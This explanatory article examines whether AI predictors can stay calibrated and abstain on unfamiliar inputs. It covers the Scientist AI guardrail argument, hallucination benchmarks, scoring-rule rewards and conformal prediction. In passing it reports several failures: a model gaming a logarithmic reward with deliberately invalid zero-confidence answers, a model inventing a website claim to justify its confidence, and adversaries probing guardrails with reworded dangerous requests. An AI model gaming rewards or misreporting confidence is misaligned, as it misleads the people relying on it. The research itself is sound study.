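A classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" works best for statements that the data settle completely, such as the result of a calculation. Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation, the predictor will classify these statements as the ideal posterior would. In his talk, Bengio drew the optimistic conclusion that, at worst, the AI will fail to report a deduction it could have made. On this view, its confident answers can be trusted, at least in the limit.

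Most questions of interest cannot be answered by deduction, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on a given day in 2030 or whether an action will hurt someone. The Scientist AI argument replaces these with questions about their probability. Once the prior and the data are fixed, the statement "the ideal posterior probability of rain is below 0.1" is either true or false, just as a 300-digit number is either prime or not, and a system with enough computation could work out which.

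This also lets the predictor express two kinds of doubt. Suppose it gives rain a probability of 0.05. If it also gives a probability of 0.99 to the statement that the ideal posterior is below 0.1, it has nearly finished the calculation. If it gives that statement a probability of 0.6, its 0.05 is a rough guess that more computation might change a lot.

A guardrail could use such probabilities with a safety margin. If the predictor's error is at most $\delta$, then

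$$\ell + \delta < Q < h - \delta \quad \Rightarrow \quad \ell < P_n < h$$

Suppose a guardrail should allow an action only if the ideal posterior probability of harm is below 1%. If $\delta$ is 0.004, the guardrail can allow the action when $Q$ is below 0.006. If $\delta$ is 0.02, no value of $Q$ is low enough, and the guardrail must block every action. A stricter limit requires a more accurate predictor, so a limit of one in a million requires $\delta$ to be smaller than one in a million.

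Nobody knows $\delta$, though, because measuring it would require $P_n$. Bengio and colleagues leave this measurement to future work and mention a separate estimator of the predictor's error as one possible direction. The bound also holds only with high probability. If the error is below 0.004 on 99.9% of questions, it could be any size on the remaining 0.1%, and unfamiliar questions are likely to be overrepresented among them.

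The predictor could instead answer questions about the ideal posterior directly, but the answers would come from the same network. A network that misjudges an unfamiliar compound may also misjudge the ideal posterior for it. During training, people can check such answers only on small problems, where they can calculate the ideal posterior. The network would have to generalise from these to problems far too large for anyone to check.

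The same difficulty weakens Bengio's claim that the worst outcome is silence. Suppose training includes only theorems with proofs that existing programs can check, and a user then asks the network about a conjecture whose shortest proof is a thousand times longer. Training does not penalise a confident wrong answer to that question, so whether the network outputs "unknown" depends on how it generalises.

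### Training questions and questions in use

The convergence assumption is about the questions the predictor is asked in use, but the loss is an average over the questions chosen for training. The only relation Bengio and colleagues require between the two sets is that the training questions include those the guardrail needs, with at least a minimum share of the total weight.

Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight, and questions about a new class of compounds make up one ten-thousandth of that. The new class then has one millionth of the training weight, so a predictor that fails to be cautious on only one training question in a million could fail on every question about the new class. If a laboratory used the predictor only for these compounds, its failure rate could be 100%. The density ratio is a million here, so the bound on the error in use does not rule this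 out.

Engineers usually deal with such a problem by collecting outcomes once the model is in use and correcting it. The Scientist AI design restricts this, because a predictor rewarded for what happens after it answers could learn to influence events. Engineers may add the new outcomes to a larger dataset and train again, but they must not use them to adjust the current predictor or to choose between versions of it. The current predictor would therefore keep making these errors until the next training run.

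The questions a predictor is asked in use can also change because people look for its weaknesses. Someone who wants a dangerous action approved will try many descriptions of it, and the descriptions that work will be ones the predictor gets wrong. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from the scope of their argument.

In other cases, the prediction itself changes the outcome, as when a trusted system forecasts a rise in share prices and so causes it. Bengio and colleagues handle this by treating the publication of a forecast as an event in the world. The predictor must be able to estimate how likely the outcome is if the system announces the probability $q$. The forecast is consistent if that estimate is also $q$.

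Suppose a run on a bank has a 10% chance if the system announces a probability of zero, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.8 points to the chance. Announcing 10% would raise the chance to 18%, so that forecast would be wrong. A consistent forecast equals the chance that results from announcing it, so it solves $q = 0.1 + 0.8q$, which gives 50%. The guardrail would decide whether to announce it. Some situations have several consistent forecasts and others have none, and separate code with explicit rules would then choose. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor about such effects by creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes. The predictor would still have to generalise from these to real banks.

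### Errors shared with the ideal posterior

A predictor that converged perfectly to the ideal posterior would still share its confident errors. In the earlier example of a drug tested only on adults, the ideal posterior could put the risk for a child at about 4% when the true risk was 60%. A predictor that also predicts 4% is confident at level 0.1, since 4% is below 5%, but it still counts as accurate and epistemically cautious. If a doctor reads this prediction as "the drug won't harm this child" and prescribes the drug on that basis, most of the children who take it will be harmed.

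The ideal posterior is a fair standard for judging whether training produces caution, because no training method can give a network information that is not in its data or prior. But "cautious" in this sense is much weaker than in everyday use.

The requirement that the past and future share causal mechanisms is meant to help here. If it holds, the network never has to learn a wholly new law after training ends. LawZero similarly argues, informally, that causal mechanisms are likely to generalise to new situations, as scientific theories do.

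The predictor still has to apply old laws to new inputs. A mechanism is a function that takes causes and some randomness and returns an effect. A drug may affect children through the same biochemistry as adults, but at enzyme levels that never occurred in the trial, so the data may not reveal what the function returns at those levels. This is much like covariate shift. The requirement therefore rules out cases in which old knowledge becomes false, but not cases in which nobody ever had the knowledge.

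In those remaining cases, the ideal posterior will be uncertain if it gives enough weight to versions of the mechanism that make different predictions about children. The trained predictor must also identify which mechanism applies. The taxi network sometimes failed at this, applying a good map to the wrong intersection.

The requirement is also easier to accept for physics than for society. The laws of physics will presumably be the same in a stock market full of AI traders, but no predictor can forecast share prices from the motion of atoms. It has to use rules about how traders behave, and AI traders may follow new ones.

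### Whether "true" keeps its meaning

The argument so far assumes that the network interprets "x is true" as people do. Bengio and colleagues expect this because of what they call semantic anchoring. A statement in factual form has to fit with its paraphrases and translations, with whatever it implies or contradicts, with measurements, and with what many different sources claim. A network that gave the words a different hidden meaning would need extra information to explain all these connections, so a preference for short explanations counts against such a meaning.

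They also argue that the new format keeps everything that ordinary language models learn from. For example, one can recover the probability that the next word is "snow" by asking how likely the author is to have written any text that begins the same way and continues with "snow". A predictor that answers such questions well needs about as much knowledge of language as a chatbot has. But they have not tested whether current training methods would produce such a predictor. They do not plan to start from an existing language model, so the predictor would have to learn language from contextualised records.

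Anchoring rules out many bizarre meanings but is less effective against a meaning close to the intended one, such as "informed people accept x". Informed people who accept a claim in English will also accept it in French, and they usually reject claims that contradict it. The two meanings differ mainly where measurements conflict with accepted opinion, or where informed people are wrong and nobody has measured anything. Only the first case produces training data that could correct the network.

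Asked at his talk which part of the programme might turn out to be hard, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent variables might drift, and that he could not completely rule this out. He suggested checking whether the predictor gives the variables the same meanings as an ordinary language model would. This would reveal unusual meanings, but an ordinary language model also learned from what people write, so it might also fail to distinguish truth from accepted opinion.

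The later paper proposes more specific tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim in factual form and as a communication act, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also test whether the predictor correctly handles the factual form of a type of statement that appears in training almost only as claims. If anchoring is weak, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to respond with uncertainty or the system to abstain. This requires the predictor to detect its own misunderstanding, but nothing would make a network uncertain if it had consistently learned the wrong meaning.

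### First tests

*Research*, LawZero's list of its papers, includes no experiment with a trained Scientist AI predictor, though it does include one on whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. The list omits the paper with the formal argument, so it is only weak evidence that no such experiment exists. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

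Some planned work is directly relevant to the convergence assumption. MATS's *LawZero* describes projects for winter 2027 at MATS, a programme in which experienced AI safety researchers supervise newer ones. Bengio and three colleagues from LawZero will supervise work on contextualisation and on estimating uncertainty in partially trained models. One proposed project would test whether attributing statements to their sources reduces bias when some data come from unreliable AI agents. To estimate uncertainty, the team is studying ensembles, calibration and other methods in synthetic environments. It is especially interested in networks that learn to sample possible explanations from an approximate posterior, so that the spread of the samples shows how uncertain a prediction is.

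In small synthetic environments, researchers can sometimes calculate the ideal posterior exactly. For example, in a world with 1,000 possible sets of rules, they could leave some kinds of question out of training, then count how often the network is confident on those questions when the posterior spreads its probability over several answers. A high count would show that convergence on the training questions does not reliably carry over to new ones, even in a very simple world. A low count would be encouraging, but the test would not require the network to interpret ordinary language or choose among more hypotheses than anyone can list.

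## Can a model be trained to express uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs?

Language models are the closest thing to a general predictor that researchers can test today. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, can teach them to attach a confidence to each answer. On the kinds of question used in training, that confidence can match the model's accuracy almost perfectly. On other kinds of question, the models in the best-documented experiment were still much better calibrated than ordinary models, but their calibration error was about seven times as large as on familiar questions.

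### Current models

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it answered about 37% wrongly (0.43 × 0.86) and declined at most 6%.

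Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat all the other Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty. That comparison does not show how often the model's confident answers are wrong, which a user would also need to know. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that finding no failures in the company's own alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Similarly, a good result on any calibration test does not establish that a model will be well calibrated in other settings.

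Abstention can greatly reduce wrong answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, the small models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly. Llama abstained on about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma abstained on less than 3% and was wrong on nearly 59%. Some larger models abstained much more, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* treats this as excessive, but an abstention rate alone can't show whether a model declined questions it would have answered correctly.

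The widest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), gave 20 leading models questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are out of date, but they show that training can improve a model's problem-solving while making it worse at recognising problems it can't solve.

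### Calibration before and after later training

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and the result is a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot that follows instructions or a reasoning model that works through problems step by step.

Plaut and his collaborators tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. Base models were well calibrated and chat models were not. Earlier research had found that more capable base models are better calibrated, but this did not hold for chat models.

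Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because its objective is a proper scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a model's probabilities for some group of texts are too high overall, scaling them all down by the same factor would lower its loss, so training tends to make that correction. The argument applies only to text like the training data.

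Rewards for right answers, by contrast, can make a model's probabilities less calibrated. Suppose a question has two possible answers and, given the model's evidence, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A model that outputs each answer with its calibrated probability is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always outputs A is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of outputting A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Plots that OpenAI published in 2023, and that Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

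Post-training does not remove all the information about which answers are likely to be wrong. A model can be badly calibrated and still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, as it would if it gave 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Plaut found that the top probability helped predict whether an answer was right in both base and chat models, and did so better in more capable models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar about reasoning models, whose internal activity distinguishes solvable problems from unsolvable ones even when the model answers both. If a model already has this information, further training may only need to connect it to the model's output.

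### Why grading rewards guesses

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers trace such errors first to pretraining and then to the way developers grade models.

They prove that errors arise in pretraining even if every training text is true. The proof turns the language model into a classifier that has to tell valid texts from errors. It counts a text as valid if the model's probability for it is above a certain threshold. The model's own error rate then satisfies

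$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times (\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. If someone's birthday never appears in the data, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier can then do no better than chance, and a calibrated base model that names a date will almost always name a wrong one.

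The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives a rough estimate of how often a base model gets such facts wrong, because it indicates how many similar facts never appear at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because each one appears many times.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This conclusion concerns the probabilities with which a model produces texts, so it doesn't rule out a predictor that is both honest and calibrated. A predictor that returns the probability that a statement is true can give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, and so be calibrated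 without asserting anything false.

Post-training could teach a model to output "I don't know" on unfamiliar inputs, but most tests give that answer no credit. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave nothing for abstaining, while the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four older benchmarks. One of them, MMLU, has four choices per question, so random guessing earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. The incentive to guess is most direct when developers also train on a benchmark, because its scoring rule then becomes the reward.

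Such grading can favour the less reliable of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. If graders had deducted 1 point for each wrong answer, o4-mini would have averaged below −0.5.

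### A penalty that sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a threshold that the examiner chooses. If an answer is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

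| Threshold, $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% likely to be right | Expected score if 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

Many school examinations have used penalties for wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in each question, and in doing so in the benchmarks developers already compete on instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model that is given the penalty can adjust how often it abstains, which is useful because some mistakes do more harm than others. Guessing wrongly what an acronym stands for usually does little harm, but guessing a lift's weight limit wrongly can be dangerous.

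Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced wrong answers from all four models but also removed some right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. They report that stating the penalties gives developers a reason to adopt such methods.

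With a penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is high enough, but it still has to estimate that probability accurately. If a model estimates 0.9 for answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer at $t = 0.75$ and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Developers can see the problem in the low score and train the model to correct it, but only for questions like those in the test.

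### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the probability directly. Their model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses what might be wrong with it, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. A right answer with 0.9 confidence scores 0.99, a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.81, and a wrong answer with 0.2 confidence scores −0.04.

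One might worry that the model could earn more by giving an answer it was sure was wrong, with a confidence of zero. The Brier score prevents this. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to report is $p$, and the expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This always rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its confidence honestly. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0.

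Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With the logarithmic score, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 25% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, which is worse than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets. Honest answers have a higher expected reward than the deliberately wrong answer only when their chance of being right is above about 65%.

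Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to output an invalid option with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its calibration error was 0.02. When they later used the logarithmic score on ordinary factual questions, the model did not learn to give invalid answers with zero confidence.

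For the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. They left both paragraphs in the prompt for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so that the model would often lack evidence. The model produced 32 responses to each question, and the training algorithm made those with above-average rewards more likely.

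They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's size. On 1,000 HotpotQA test questions with both paragraphs present, a model trained only to answer correctly had an error of 0.37, and the model with the new reward had an error of 0.03. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

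### How much calibration carried over

Damani and colleagues then tested both models on six other datasets without further training.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the new reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
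| GPQA (expert-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered the calibration error by an average of 0.25 on these datasets, about three quarters of the 0.34 reduction on HotpotQA. Relative to the original base model, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.03 on HotpotQA but only from 0.40 to 0.21 on these datasets, less than two fifths of the HotpotQA improvement.

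The average also combines errors in opposite directions. On CommonsenseQA, the model got only 8.7% of answers wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of the 0.30 calibration error, and most of the error must come from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got only 12.1% right, so most of the error must come from overconfidence. The model was underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, as one would expect if its confidence had stayed close to values that suited its training questions. Its accuracy on held-out questions like the training ones, with some paragraphs missing, was 44.4%.

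If the model had given the same answers on the six datasets but always stated a confidence of 0.5, its average calibration error would have been about 0.23, only slightly worse than the 0.21 it achieved. This comparison is crude, but it suggests that much of the gain over the ordinary model could come simply from no longer stating near-certainty.

The trained model's average Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 it would get from a constant confidence of 0.5, so uniform hedging can't fully explain the result. On the new datasets, it also gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. It had learned something about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, and some of that carried over to the new datasets.

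On a SimpleQA question about who won the 2018 Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, the ordinary model named the wrong scientist with 100% confidence. The model with the new reward also named the wrong person, but with an appropriately low confidence of 25%. Its written analysis justified the low confidence with an invented claim that the Oceanography Society's website did not name a winner, although the model had no access to any website.

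Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and training questions. Training on 15,000 mathematics problems gave an error of 0.25 on five datasets outside mathematics, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training. They also trained two other models on HotpotQA and tested them on the six other datasets. The error was 0.20 instead of 0.48 for OLMo-2, and 0.17 instead of 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The improvement on new tasks therefore occurs in more than one model, though all of these models are small by current standards.

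They also trained separate classifiers to estimate whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Two of these differed only in their loss function. Their calibration errors were 0.07 and 0.09 on HotpotQA, but 0.24 and 0.33 on the other datasets. As with D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers, the test on familiar data did not show how much their calibration would differ on the other datasets.

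These datasets differ from HotpotQA in subject and difficulty, but they are a fairly mild form of distribution shift, because they all consist of text questions with known answers and the base model had probably read about most of the subjects in pretraining. Even so, Damani and colleagues found that the model often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when they sampled it repeatedly on the same question. The confidences in competing answers should add up to at most 1, but on the new datasets they often added up to more.

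### Rewards for abstaining

A simpler method gives the model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and an amount in between for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.5, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, this method lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.31, and the average error on the other datasets from 0.46 to 0.35. They measured this by telling the model never to abstain and to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do. The reward also explains the weak result, because it depends only on whether the chance of being right is above or below 50%, so training never teaches the model to distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance.

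Rewards for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. Suppose that early in training it answers a type of question correctly 10% of the time. Attempts then earn 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0.5, so the model soon stops attempting these questions. It then can't learn to answer them, even if more practice would have raised its accuracy to 80%.

*KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and reports a training run in which the model quickly came to abstain on every question. Its method uses reinforcement learning to find the limits of what a model knows, so that the model abstains only on questions beyond them. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, it reduced the rate of wrong answers by 38.6% for a Llama 3.1 model and by 20.3% for a Qwen2.5 model, compared with prompting alone. Accuracy rose by 4.0% and 3.3%, respectively. Earlier methods that rewarded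 abstention had reduced accuracy.

*KARL* also tests whether abstention carries over to general knowledge, biomedical questions and school science. Models trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward did not abstain on any of these datasets, so a change of subject alone does not produce abstention. But these tests change the subject more than the type of task, and abstention rates do not measure calibration.

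*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the size of the reward for abstaining. Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Developers can adjust this reward to change how often a model abstains, but they would still have to check whether it has the same effect on a new kind of task.

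### Caution as a learned behaviour

Learned caution can be underspecified like any other learned behaviour, because several rules for when to express doubt may fit the training questions equally well. In the HotpotQA training data, wrong answers were usually due to a missing paragraph, so a model could earn a good reward by giving a low confidence whenever the paragraphs didn't contain the answer. That rule is useless for a mathematics problem, which has no paragraphs and where the risk is a mistake in reasoning. No one has shown that the model learned this rule.

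In the mathematics experiments, one habit carried over to other subjects when it should not have. In one version, the researchers first showed the model 500 examples of careful analysis of possible errors, then trained it with the new reward on problems with numerical answers. Calibration on other subjects improved, but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. The model often worked out the right answer to a question outside mathematics, then gave an apparently random number as its final answer. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Misplaced confidence is harder to notice than a number given in answer to a history question, because an unjustified confidence of 0.9 looks the same as a justified one.

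The model's confidence also depends on what the grader counts as right. For a question about the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, the answer key has "Lithuanian-born French". The trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. HotpotQA's grading requires an exact match, so this counts as an error, although most people would call it at least partly right. The reward therefore trains the model to estimate the chance that its wording will match the key. On CommonsenseQA, another language model judged the answers more flexibly, which may be one reason the trained model's confidence there was too low.

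The best reason to expect learned caution to transfer is that the model already contains some information about its own errors. Damani and colleagues suggest that their model benefits from using the same internal representations to answer a question and to judge the answer. The written analysis also helps a little, since calibration error on the new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26 when they told the trained model to skip it. Asking the ordinary model to write one lowered its error only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

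However, the internal signal may be hard to use on new tasks. Damani and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a confidence from the ordinary model's internal numbers, on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, it gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Plaut's results suggest that the signal is stronger in more capable models, so learned caution may transfer better in them. But the experiments with scoring-rule rewards used models far smaller than today's largest.

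Damani and colleagues expect longer training on more varied questions to help. Variety would make it harder for the model to rely on a single cue such as a missing paragraph. But this kind of reward can only use questions with known answers. Nobody can score a prediction about a new compound's effect on people until some people have been exposed to it, so the model has to learn caution about such a compound from other questions. Scientist AI's proposed objective would depend on the same kind of transfer.

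## What methods make a predictor abstain when it may be wrong?

Engineers can make a predictor more cautious after training by adding a separate rule that determines when to use its answer, when to withhold it and when to call a person. Some of these rules have mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee depends on a condition that may fail on new inputs.

A rule for when to abstain only helps if something observable separates the predictor's failures from its successes. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou, Casares and colleagues imagine six self-driving systems that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One system's performance depends mostly on how winding the road is, so its owner can keep it off the roads it handles badly. Two others fail in no simple pattern, so their owners can avoid failures only by not using the car.

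### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, turns a predictor's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version. Suppose a clinic has a network that gives a probability to each of 20 diagnoses, and the clinic wants sets that contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients.

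The clinic sets aside 99 patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records the network has never seen. For each one it calculates a score, which is one minus the probability the network gave to the right diagnosis, so a high score means a bad mistake. It then sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient consists of every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.15. In general, with $n$ scores and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position

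$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case her set contains the right diagnosis. The argument requires no assumptions about the network. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even scores that are random noise would give valid sets, though useless ones.

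The clinic could act on sets with one diagnosis and send all other patients to a specialist, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to just the patients the clinic keeps. Out of 1,000 patients, about 100 will have sets that miss the right diagnosis. If 400 patients have sets with a single diagnosis, all 100 misses could be among them, an error rate of 25%. Limiting errors among the patients the clinic keeps requires a different procedure, called selective classification, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe.

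The guarantee is also an average over all patients. The simple version tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Suppose 90% of the clinic's patients are adults, whose sets contain the right diagnosis 98% of the time, and 10% are children, whose sets contain it only 18% of the time. The overall rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.90, as guaranteed.

### When the new inputs are different

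If a children's hospital adopts the same network and cut-off, coverage falls from 90% to 18%. A child's score will usually be near the top of a ranking made up mostly of adults, so the proof, which requires every place in the ranking to be equally likely, no longer applies. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes the assumption that calibration and test data come from the same source as "rarely realistic in practice".

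*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adapts conformal prediction to cases where only the mix of inputs changes. It weights each calibration score by the density ratio, which is the density of that input in use divided by its density in calibration. If children make up 10% of patients in calibration and all of them in use, each child's score gets a weight of 10 and each adult's gets 0. The new patient also gets a weight of 10, and because her score is unknown, the method treats it as infinitely bad. The cut-off is the lowest score for which the scores at or below it hold at least 90% of the total weight.

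If ten of the 99 calibration patients are children, their scores carry 10/11 of the weight, or 91%, and the cut-off is the largest of the ten. If only eight are children, their scores carry 8/9, or 89%, so no finite cut-off reaches 90% and the set contains all 20 diagnoses. This is a sensible form of abstention, because eight scores are too few to support a 90% guarantee.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a simple model to a quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with new random splits. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true noise level 90.2% of the time on similar data, but 82.2% of the time after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Reweighting with the true density ratio raised this to 90.8%.

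Coverage also varied more from one split to the next, because reweighting makes the calibration set smaller in effect. A common formula for the effective number of scores is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With ten children and 89 adults, this gives 100²/1,000 = 10. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a density ratio of about 21. Some bounds on how misleading a particular calibration set can be are then the same as they would be for a set 21 times smaller.

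According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), similar weights can also correct for a change in how common each answer is. But reweighting does not help if the same symptoms start to indicate a different disease, and the guarantee does not cover kinds of patients that could never have appeared in the calibration data. The hospital also has to know the density ratio or estimate it accurately, which takes many unlabelled cases.

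### Waiting until the hypotheses agree

Other methods give guarantees even when an adversary chooses the new inputs. In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh defined "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then sees the right answer, perhaps with noise. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate to within a chosen tolerance. The number of times it abstains must also stay below a fixed limit, however many inputs it gets.

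A learner can abstain whenever it may be wrong if it has a finite list of hypotheses and the data has no noise. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when all of them agree. When they disagree, it abstains, sees the right answer and removes the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with $N$ hypotheses abstains at most $N-1$ times.

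The learner may still abstain many times. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 food additives is poisonous, and the learner has to judge them one at a time. Until it finds the poison, one of its remaining hypotheses is that the next additive is poisonous, so it may abstain 999 times, and a laboratory has to test the additive each time. A learner that called every additive safe until it saw a counterexample would make only one mistake, but somebody would eat the poison as a result.

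Other problems need far fewer abstentions. If the answer is a fixed weighted sum of ten measurements, ten suitably different examples determine all the weights, so the learner has to abstain at most ten times.

The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list and somebody supplies the answer after each abstention. If the true hypothesis is missing, the remaining ones can all give the same wrong answer, as in the earlier example of a drug tested only on adults.

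In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels after training. Their learner gets labelled training examples from one source and a batch of unlabelled test examples that anyone may have chosen, even an adversary who knows how the learner works. It first fits a classifier to the training examples. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees on many of the test examples. It abstains on the test examples where the two disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

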